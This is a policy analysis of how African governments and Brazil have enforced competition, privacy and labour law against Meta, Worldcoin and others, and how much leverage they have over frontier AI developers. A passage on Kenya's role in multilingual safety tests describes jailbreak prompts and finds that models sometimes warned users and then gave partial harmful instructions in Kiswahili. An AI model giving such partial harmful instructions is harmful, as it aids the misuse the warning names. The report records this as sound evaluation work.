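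South Africa's experience is less encouraging. Parliament passed the privacy law in 2013, but the regulator's first members took office only in December 2016, and most of the law took effect in 2020. *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the regulator planned to hire more people although money was tight. Its pay budget rose by 29% in 2025/26, but the increase for 2026/27 is under 3%. The regulator still lists inadequate staffing among its weaknesses. It also hasn't finished the procedural rules for the privacy enforcement committee, but hopes to publish them by March 2027.

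A law therefore seems necessary for a specialised regulator but doesn't guarantee that the regulator will keep growing. Even in Kenya, government funding for the data protection office fell by about 5% in 2024/25, from 857 million shillings to 810.3 million. A new AI commissioner would compete with that office for the same money and few specialists.

The objection is strongest for uses of AI that no existing regulator covers, and weakest for lending, where Kenya's existing regulators could train a small team before Parliament passes a new law. A statute for the other uses could start with a short list of AI systems and add more as the number of inspectors grows. Ten inspectors could realistically cover a few hundred systems, but not every AI system in finance, farming, health care and education.

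## Have these countries made foreign technology companies comply?

Foreign technology companies have obeyed some orders from these countries and avoided others by negotiating. Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises, deleted its Kenyan data after a court order. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed how it used Brazilians' posts to train AI. In Nigeria, Meta avoided one large fine and was negotiating over another, of $220 million, in September 2026. The regulators and claimants all relied on competition, privacy, labour or constitutional law, because none of these countries had an AI statute.

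### Nigeria's $220 million order against Meta

The largest penalty resulted from a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating the new policy in May 2021, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), and treated the misuse of data as both a competition and a privacy problem. A user who disliked the new terms could hardly leave if all her customers and relatives were on WhatsApp. Meta offered changes in April 2024, but the commission found them inadequate.

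In July 2024, after a 38-month joint investigation with the data protection commission, the FCCPC fined Meta $220 million. JURIST (2024) lists five violations:

- denying Nigerians control over their own data
- transferring and sharing data without authorisation, including abroad
- treating Nigerian users worse than others
- abusing a dominant market position
- tying services together

Meta appealed to a specialised tribunal, where both sides made their final arguments in January 2025, according to the FCCPC. The tribunal upheld the penalty that April. It gave Meta 60 days to pay and ordered it to return to its 2016 terms for sharing WhatsApp data (Legit.ng, *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*). Meta also had to publish a new data policy and prove it was complying. WhatsApp said that it couldn't run the service in Nigeria "or globally" without Meta's infrastructure,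 and that it would appeal and ask for a stay (Leadership).

Meta then said in court papers, quoted by Dawn, that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. By then it faced nearly $290 million in fines from three Nigerian agencies, Nairametrics (2025) reported. The government accused Meta of running a pressure campaign, according to Semafor's *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps* (2025), and the FCCPC said that leaving Nigeria wouldn't cancel the company's obligations.

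Meta threatened to leave Nigeria over a $220 million fine, but its services were still running two months after the payment deadline, and neither side would say whether it had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). On 14 September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC, which is the latest known stage of the dispute. There was no sign of a deal or a payment by early December. It is also unclear whether WhatsApp went back to its 2016 terms, which would matter more to most users than a fine paid to the state.

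Still, the $220 million penalty against Meta shows how strong an existing law can be. Nigeria's digital economy bill would cap a fine at 2% of a company's annual revenue in the country, so Meta would have to earn $11 billion a year there before a single fine could reach that amount.

### The privacy fine that Nigeria dropped

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission ran its own case against Meta. After 17 months, it concluded that the company had not asked users for specific consent to behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on a record of what people do online. In February 2025, the commission fined Meta $32.8 million and issued detailed orders. Meta went to court, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing.

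The two sides settled that October, and a federal court approved the terms on 3 November 2025. The terms were not public until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies, which it described in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026).

| The commission's orders, February 2025 | The settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay $32.8 million | No fine; Meta pays the commission's lawyers |
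| Get specific consent for behavioural advertising | Use "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Follow the statute's general rules on impact assessments |
| Send no data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers abroad |
| Stop collecting data about people who don't use its services | Nothing specific |
| Give Nigerians similar opportunities to users in Europe and the United States | Nothing |

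PPC Land's report that Meta settled "for $32.8 million" is misleading, because the commission set the fine aside. The commission also gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters, though it can act on later violations. Neither side admitted wrongdoing.

The commission's spokesman defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without relying only on fines. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, pointed out that the law already required most of what Meta promised. He saw no strong evidence that the company had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. His criticism is persuasive, since a promise to use "best endeavours" is much harder to enforce than an order to obtain consent.

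But the commission may have had good reason to fear losing. In June 2026 a federal court threw out one of the three penalties that had made up the $290 million, a ₦60 billion (about $44 million) sanction that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Meta's local company. The judge found that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*.

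Also in June 2026, the data protection commission launched a two-year programme with Meta's support to raise awareness of privacy and strengthen compliance (allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026)). The programme could be useful, but the commission is building its own capacity with help from a company it regulates.

### What Nigerian users won for themselves

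The privacy lawyer Olumide Babalola wrote that many people had expected the data protection case to produce a landmark African judgment. The settlement prevented that. Less than a year later, a private case that Babalola helped to argue produced a ruling on consent.

On 25 September 2026 the High Court of Lagos State ruled against Meta in a case brought by a non-profit group and five individual users. Justice A.F. Pokanu held that accepting Meta's terms of service was not the same as agreeing to profiling for adverts, and that Meta had transferred data abroad unlawfully. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the claimants were awarded $100,000, or 0.05% of the $200 million they had asked for. Meta had argued, among other things, that it was a Delaware company and had never advertised an office at the Lagos address in the claim.

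The order for Meta to bring its Nigerian data processing into line with the law may be the more important part of the judgment. Meta had until 20 November to file a sworn statement that it had done so. It is unclear whether Meta filed the statement or has appealed.

Other users have had mixed results. In January 2026 a court found that a false video about the health of Femi Falana, a well-known human rights lawyer, breached his privacy and the data protection statute. Meta had deleted the video before the ruling (SCC Online). But a woman who sued Meta for $25 million in Delta State lost because she hadn't shown that the company misused her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). Individual users rarely have access to a company's internal records, but a regulator can demand them, so private lawsuits work best alongside an official investigation.

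### Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin began scanning Kenyans' irises in 2023 to give each person a digital proof that they were human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project. Thousands of people queued in Nairobi for the scans and free cryptocurrency. The government suspended the project within weeks. In later court papers, the operators said they had stopped all activity in Kenya after the data protection commissioner cancelled their registrations (Kenya Law (2024)).

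The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, asked the High Court to order the deletion of the scans Worldcoin had already collected. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that Worldcoin had collected the data without a proper impact assessment, and that consent obtained with an offer of cryptocurrency was invalid. She also cancelled the approvals that had let the company process the data, according to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*. Worldcoin had seven days to delete the scans under the commissioner's supervision, Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reported.

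The commissioner's office confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after that deadline (Nairobi Law Monthly). *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) quotes the office's notice, which covered "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The Katiba Institute welcomed the result and praised the office for making sure the company complied.

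This is the clearest case of compliance in the four countries, but outsiders can't fully check it. MPs had asked in mid-2025 how anyone would independently verify the deletion, and Dawan Africa reported that public verification has been limited. An inspector can confirm that files are gone from a server, but it is much harder to show that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

### Suing Meta in Nairobi

Kenyan courts have also used labour law to assert jurisdiction over Meta. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta over trauma, low pay and the alleged punishment of workers who tried to organise. Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and hadn't employed him, but in February 2023 the employment court refused to remove it from the case.

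More than 180 other moderators sued the same year, after Sama closed its moderation business. They said that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta's next contractor had refused to hire them. In an interim ruling in June 2023, the employment court treated Meta as their principal employer and told the companies to provide psychological care. Meta appealed in both cases, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that the lawsuits could go ahead in Kenya.

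In a third case, Abrham Meareg, whose father was killed in Ethiopia in 2021 after hostile posts about him on Facebook, sued Meta with the researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute. They say that Facebook's recommendation algorithm spread hatred during the Ethiopian civil war, and they want Meta to change it and pay about $2.4 billion into a fund for victims. In April 2025 the High Court decided that it could hear the case, which relies on constitutional rights.

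These rulings settle where people can sue Meta, but no final judgment on whether it owes them anything appears to be public. Meanwhile, much of the moderation work has left Kenya. Meta's next contractor employed moderators in Ghana, where workers have complained of similar conditions. A win in Nairobi might therefore compensate the people who sued without improving conditions for current moderators. Kenya's government also wants outsourcing jobs, and a 2024 bill proposed protecting the foreign clients of outsourcing companies from such lawsuits. It is unclear whether that protection became law.

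### South Africa's terms for Google and AI companies

In October 2023, South Africa's Competition Commission began an inquiry, instead of a prosecution, into whether search engines, social media and AI chatbots were taking readers and advertising money from the country's news publishers. The commission can impose remedies after such an inquiry without proving that a company broke the law, but companies can appeal to the Competition Tribunal, so both sides have a reason to negotiate.

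Google agreed to a package worth R688 million (about $40 million) over five years, which the commission announced with its final report in November 2025. In its provisional report that February, the commission had suggested R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years, or at least R900 million in total. The final package was substantially smaller, but it gave publishers a commitment without years of appeals.

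The terms for AI companies were lighter. The companies were to give publishers ways to control how chatbots use their articles, with training and support. The commission did not set a price for articles that developers had already used to train their models. A publisher can keep future articles out of a model by blocking the AI company's software, but this does not affect those already used, and the publisher may lose readers who find news through chatbots. It is unclear how fully the companies have carried out these terms.

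In July 2026 Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, told the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) to investigate Meta, Google, X and AI platforms after news organisations complained that the companies used articles without permission (allAfrica's *Tinubu Directs FCCPC to Investigate Meta, Google, X, AI Platforms* (2026)). No result appears to be public yet.

### Brazil's pause on training with users' posts

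Brazil's data protection authority came closer than any of the African regulators to controlling how an AI model was trained. In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data this way or be fined R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The authority found that Meta had no adequate legal ground for the training, had explained it poorly, had made it hard to object, and was using children's posts without enough protection.

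Meta called the order a step backwards for innovation, and in July it switched off some generative AI features in Brazil. It didn't threaten to close Facebook or Instagram. On 30 August the authority lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to:

1. Tell users about the training through the apps and by email.
2. Offer a simpler form for objecting, including for people without an account.
3. Leave out data from the accounts of under-18s while the authority's investigation continued.

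Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. The daily fine probably did little to change the company's position, because 59 days of fines would have totaled only about $530,000. Meta had more to lose from a long delay to its AI products in one of its largest markets.

Meta can still train on users' posts unless they object, which was the part of the policy that mattered most to the company. The order also applied only to data from Brazil, so Meta could continue training the same models on posts from other countries.

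### Would a local office help?

A bill from Senator Ned Nwoko to amend Nigeria's Data Protection Act would require social media platforms to open physical offices in the country. It passed its second reading in March 2025 but does not appear to have become law. An office would give users somewhere to deliver court papers and make it harder for a company to dispute its address. The office might also hold money or equipment that a court could seize.

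The cases so far suggest that a local office is useful but less important than its supporters hope. Courts in Lagos and Nairobi ruled against Meta's American parent company without relying on a local office, while the Nigerian advertising regulator's sanction failed even though Meta has a Nigerian company.

Brazil's dispute with X, formerly Twitter, is a better test. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office instead of obeying the Supreme Court's orders to block certain accounts. The court then ordered internet providers to block the whole platform. X appointed a legal representative, paid fines of about R$28.6 million (roughly $5 million) and returned on 8 October. Losing access to its Brazilian users seems to have put more pressure on X than any action the court could take against a local office.

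A local office also gives a government staff it can threaten, which is dangerous if the government wants to silence critics. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021 after the platform deleted a post by the president, and the terms on which the government let it return remain largely secret. Requiring companies to appoint a legal representative, as Vietnam does for some high-risk AI systems, would also make it possible to deliver court papers. It would cost less than requiring a local office, since small platforms could share a representative instead of each opening an office.

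### Which orders worked

| Case | Law | Presence in the country | Threat to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: $220 million penalty | Competition and consumer protection | Many users and a local company | Yes | Tribunal upheld it; settlement talks in September 2026 |
| Nigeria: data protection commission | Privacy | The same | Yes | Fine and specific orders dropped |
| Nigeria: Lagos users | Constitution and privacy | The same | None known | $100,000 and a compliance order; outcome unclear |
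| Kenya: Worldcoin | Privacy | Users and scanning sites | Stopped operating after losing its registration | Regulator confirmed deletion |
| Kenya: moderators | Labour and constitution | Contractor's staff | Work moved abroad | Lawsuits can proceed |
| South Africa: news inquiry | Competition | Users, publishers and Google's local business | None known | Negotiated funding and terms |
| Brazil: AI training | Privacy | Many users and a local company | No, but switched off AI features | Suspension lifted on conditions |

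Competition law produced the most money, at least on paper, while privacy law led to the clearest changes in how companies handled data. Labour law reached a company that said it employed nobody in the country. A government can also combine these laws, as Nigeria did against WhatsApp.

Orders seem to work best when a company can obey them in one country without rebuilding its service. Worldcoin could delete Kenyan scans, and Meta could exclude Brazilian teenagers' posts. Nigeria's order to separate WhatsApp's data from the rest of Meta required much deeper changes to the company's global systems, and Meta fought it much harder. Brazil and Kenya also controlled something the companies wanted, such as permission to collect data or launch a product, whereas Nigeria was mostly trying to collect a fine for past conduct.

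Meta's threat to leave Nigeria may not have been serious. It still operates there, and leaving would have lost it tens of millions of users. But the threat may have helped Meta in the privacy case, since the commission's spokesman said the regulator wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". *Evidence-Based Review of the Case of Meta Platforms Inc. v. Federal Government* (Ladan, 2026) calls the dispute a watershed for digital regulation in Africa. That seems too strong while one fine no longer stands and the other is under negotiation.

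These cases also don't affect most of AI development. Brazil's authority controlled which posts Meta could use, but it didn't examine the resulting model or ask how Meta had tested it. Deleting a photograph or a post from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Privacy law also gives regulators little power over tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because those tests may involve no personal data. The Ethiopian case in Nairobi could go further if the court ordered Meta to change its recommendation algorithm, but that algorithm ranks posts that Kenyans and Ethiopians see every day. A court in Nairobi or Lagos would have a much weaker basis for acting against a developer that trains a model in California and sells it through other companies.

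## Can these governments influence frontier developers?

South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have very little direct influence over how frontier developers train and test their models. Together they have about 3% of the world's AI users, and they probably account for less than 1% of a large American developer's revenue. They have a better chance of influencing developers indirectly. Kenya helps write international safety tests, and African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a model because an African government asked.

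### What the four markets are worth

A government can influence a company by setting conditions for selling in its market. This works if leaving would cost the company more than complying. The table combines Microsoft's estimates of AI use in early 2026 with rounded population figures.

| | Working-age people | Share using AI | Users | Share of the world's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 43 million | 23.1% | 10 million | 1.1% |
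| Nigeria | 133 million | 10.1% | 13 million | 1.4% |
| Kenya | 35 million | 8.7% | 3 million | 0.3% |
| Rwanda | 9 million | 7.2% | 0.6 million | 0.1% |
| All four | 220 million | 12% | 27 million | 2.9% |
| Africa | 880 million | 9% (assumed) | 80 million | 8% |
| World | 5.3 billion | 17.8% | 940 million | 100% |

The Nigerian number could be well off, because Microsoft's rate for Nigeria is probably a regional average.

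User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude came from outside the United States. But only about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from there, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of total revenue. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but the head of OpenAI's Indian business said it is hard to turn them into paying subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

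No developer appears to publish its revenue from any of the four countries, but a rough estimate is possible. The four countries produce about 1% of the world's output outside the United States. If Anthropic's foreign revenue were proportional to the size of each economy, they would account for about 0.3% of the company's total revenue. All of Africa would account for a little over 1%, and the EU for about 8%.

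The true African share is probably lower, because people in richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic found in 2025 that Nigeria's use was a fifth of what its working-age population would predict.

On this estimate, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $165 million by leaving all four countries. It would have no financial reason to accept a condition that cost more than that, such as retraining a model. But it might well agree to a cheap condition, such as publishing its safety scores in Hausa and Swahili.

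### Why future users may matter more

AI use in Africa is growing from a low base. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth in ChatGPT users since July 2023. If people in the four countries used AI at the current American rate of 31.3%, those countries would have about 69 million users instead of 27 million at their present populations. Africa's population is also growing faster than any other continent's.

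A developer has reasons to care about these users before they pay much. People get used to one assistant, and local programmers build products on one company's models, so a rival that arrives first may be hard to displace. A developer can also earn advertising revenue from people who will never buy a subscription. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT adverts in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

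The growth is far from certain. *Faster AI Adoption Could Lift Africa's GDP by 4%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that faster adoption could raise the continent's output by up to 4% over ten years. That is twenty times the gain the fund expects on the current path, which would therefore be only about 0.2%.

These governments would also find it hard to threaten developers with the loss of future customers. A minister in Nairobi can't promise what the government will do in 2040, and voters would blame her today if ChatGPT became unavailable. Developers can also win those future customers with free licences and training courses, without changing their models.

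### What stronger leverage looks like

The EU can demand much more of developers because its market is large. Besides inspecting general-purpose models and ordering changes, the European Commission can now restrict a model's sale or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. Nigeria's digital economy bill would cap a fine at 2% of the company's revenue in Nigeria, which might be about $1 million for the same developer.

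Few other governments have tried anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in twenty places without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most duties fall on the companies and public bodies that use AI, partly because existing regulators already supervised them.

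Even the EU's powers are largely untested, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under them as of early December 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, Anton Leicht thinks the EU's enforcement against these companies is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity.

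Researchers disagree about whether the Brussels effect will reach African users of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that it will, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signed the code would find it expensive to keep a less safe version for other markets. The opposing argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only Europeans the full risk documents. Both could be right, in which case Kenyans would get the safer model but their regulator wouldn't get the documents. Kenya could address this with a short rule requiring developers to hand over whatever safety documents they already give the EU.

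### Public procurement

A health ministry could refuse to buy an AI service unless the developer agreed to test it in local languages, report serious incidents and give six months' notice before retiring a model. Other ministries could then reuse the contract terms.

There is little sign that any of the four governments has bargained this way. Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic could contain such terms, but neither side has published it. *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in June that Kenya was discussing a regional training centre in Nairobi with OpenAI. A government competing with its neighbours to host such a centre is in a weak position to demand test results as well.

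A government may also be buying from a company that didn't develop the model. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through partners such as Amazon and Google. A ministry that bought Claude through a cloud company could negotiate over price, storage and support, but the cloud company couldn't change how Anthropic trains the model. Procurement therefore gives a government a fair amount of control over its own service but very little over the model itself.

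### Languages, data work and minerals

Developers need text and speech to improve their models in African languages, and some of the best material is in broadcasters' archives, court records and parliamentary debates. A government could license this material on the condition that the developer publishes its models' test scores in the relevant language. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes the absence of African languages from large models as a major concern for the continent's policymakers.

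Developers have some commercial reason to accept a government's terms for local-language data. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth in AI use to models that work better in Asian languages. But Hausa and Yoruba compete for developers' attention with languages that have bigger markets. OpenAI says more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the three largest of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Demand for Arabic helps Egypt and Morocco more than Nigeria. A government also loses its leverage once the data is public, because a company can then copy it and ignore the wishes of whoever collected it.

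Workers who label training data and moderate content are another possible source of pressure, because models and platforms depend on their work. Kenyan moderators have sued Meta, but much of their work has since moved to Ghana and elsewhere. Minimum labour standards across several countries would make moving less attractive. These standards would improve pay and conditions but wouldn't give labour ministries a say in how a company tests its models.

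Minerals give African governments less leverage over frontier developers than they appear to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled that year. An African government can therefore affect a world price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and frontier developers are several steps away from any mine, since they rent or buy computers whose chips other companies designed and manufactured. If a government banned exports to pressure OpenAI into publishing a safety report, the ban would hurt carmakers and miners first.

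Electricity is more directly connected to AI. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal power. A host government can attach conditions to land and power permits, such as a share of the computing time for local researchers. However, countries compete for these projects, so they usually offer tax breaks instead of setting conditions. A developer can also train its models elsewhere.

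### Joint bargaining

Africa as a whole would still bring in only slightly more than 1% of the developer's revenue in the estimate above, so African states would probably need partners such as India and Brazil for a threat to leave the market to have much effect. A joint African position would matter more because it would be simpler for developers to meet. A company is more likely to run one Swahili safety test for all of East Africa than a separate one for each country. The African Union's model legislation could set out such a position.

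No such coalition has confronted a frontier developer yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the bargaining power of the Global South still needs research. African states have also missed chances to shape existing agreements. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights body, helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, and none was African. Ghana and Cameroon joined the committee that negotiated it as observers in 2025, after the Council had adopted the text.

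### What Kenya has changed in safety tests

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI models. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after a meeting in Seoul in July, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

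The network has published three joint tests. Kenya took part in the second, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, including Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and another model judged the answers. Staff at the other institutes then checked the judgements in their own languages.

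The Kenyan team reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In Kiswahili, as in several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Nonsense answers were more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Developers could use findings like these, but the report doesn't identify which model produced which results, so it puts little public pressure on either company.

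Kenya had a larger role in the third test, in July 2025, on AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan staff built new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from Singapore and the UK, which led the test, only one other institute contributed new tasks. Kenya's contribution is the clearest case of an African participant changing the content of an international AI test. Fraud and impersonation are among the harms that Kenyans already report.

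However, Kenya did not control the test. A lead institute ran the Kenyan tasks and scored the answers by its own method. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The same is true of Canada, a much richer country, so money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had chosen this role.

The third test also showed that automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that relied on one could badly misjudge how safe its model is for Kiswahili speakers. A Kenyan tester could catch this kind of failure, which a company in California could easily miss.

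*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that people may hear about Kenya's work on agents and conclude that someone has checked Kiswahili safety in general. The agent tasks don't cover jailbreaks, for example. The earlier exercise did, but only on two models from 2024.

### Who can run a test alone

Kenya's influence would grow if it could run and repeat its own tests. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings and found that only two were highly independent. Those two, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti, controlled both the design of their tests and the computers they used.

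Neither project was expensive. Sunbird's study of how much training data its speech models needed used about 20 hours of computing time on advanced chips, which a foundation paid for. SAfriSenti had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label data. A government could afford several tests on this scale, though examining a frontier model for dangerous cyber skills would cost much more.

Access to the models is harder to get. None of the twelve projects reported access to a commercial model before its release or to its internal workings, so any evidence they produced came after the company had decided to launch. The African research community Masakhane built a benchmark called Uhura and used free credits from OpenAI to test the company's own models. OpenAI could decline to fund the next round, though its support doesn't make the results wrong. Kenya is similarly dependent, because most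 of its AI research funding comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This seems reasonable for Kenya to request, since it would put little burden on the other members. It would also let Kenya repeat its fraud tasks when a new model comes out.

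Regulators with more power can also use good tests. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network and ran some of the agent tests. If a Kenyan task showed that a model readily helped scammers, the office could ask the developer about that task and use its legal powers to get an answer. There is no public example of this yet, but it is the most plausible way for work in Nairobi to affect how developers in California train their models.

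### African roles at the UN

Scientific reports give small countries a way to put problems on the agenda. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each nominated an expert to the panel that advised on the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI but does not set rules. No public record shows what the three experts changed in the text. Kimaiyo reported that researchers presented the findings of the 2026 edition to Kenyan policymakers at Daystar University in September 2026.

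The UN now has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve from February 2026 to February 2029. They include Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, Rita Orji of Nigeria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda. iAfrikan's *The Quiet Rise of African Intelligence* counts eight Africans, a fifth of the panel. The countries named in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* do not include Kenya or Rwanda. Nabende told AI4D, a research network, that she wanted to bring in scientific evidence from the Global South. The panel also includes a research director from Meta, so companies are represented too.

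The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva in July 2026. Both were set up under the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the compact, so an African diplomat had a central part in drafting the compromise. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a company to do anything.

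Political interest in AI has risen quickly. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). African leaders asked that same month for a greater say in the rules (Kihaki, *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*). Kenya also plans to lead an African AI safety initiative. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) traces its momentum to a session between President Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron at a summit in Nairobi.

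### The call for a framework within a year

At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

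The next day he told the Security Council that this should include common baselines for frontier systems and accountability for the companies that build them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action concentrated on AI capacity. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in that capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Such a pool would help African institutes run their own tests if its rules reserved time for testing. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister went further with a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", described in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

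The deadline looks very ambitious because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and his successor will have to lead most of the work. African states hold 28% of the votes in the General Assembly, twice the EU's share. But a General Assembly resolution wouldn't bind the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

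African governments would also have to decide what to ask for. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed 35 speeches and statements from ten African countries and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. All of them promoted AI as a way to develop the economy. The risks they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and they rarely mentioned the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models. The sample is small and leaves out some texts because of language, but the findings fit the outcome in Bridgetown, where countries asked for chips and investment. Those requests are sensible for a poor country, but a developer can grant them without making its models safer.

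### What sceptics and optimists expect

Sceptics think developers will ignore small markets or withhold products from them. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI, since they can't control how companies build it. The think tank Chatham House, which Schwab and colleagues also cite, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. If they are right, a strict Kenyan or Nigerian rule for frontier models would lead to delayed launches, missing features or a compliance document with little substance, and the UN would miss Guterres's deadline or agree on a text that places no duties on companies.

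Optimists argue that these governments' influence would come more from numbers and knowledge than from money. Many states acting together could supply votes and make a global agreement look legitimate, and their testers could find failures that developers had missed. One version of this view in Schwab and colleagues' review is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary tests gradually become what regulators and customers expect. Developers would start to publish safety results in Swahili and Hausa, credit African testers when fixing faults, and give some of them access before release. The EU or the UK would adopt tests written in Africa, and a UN framework would include a common testing method that African institutes helped write.

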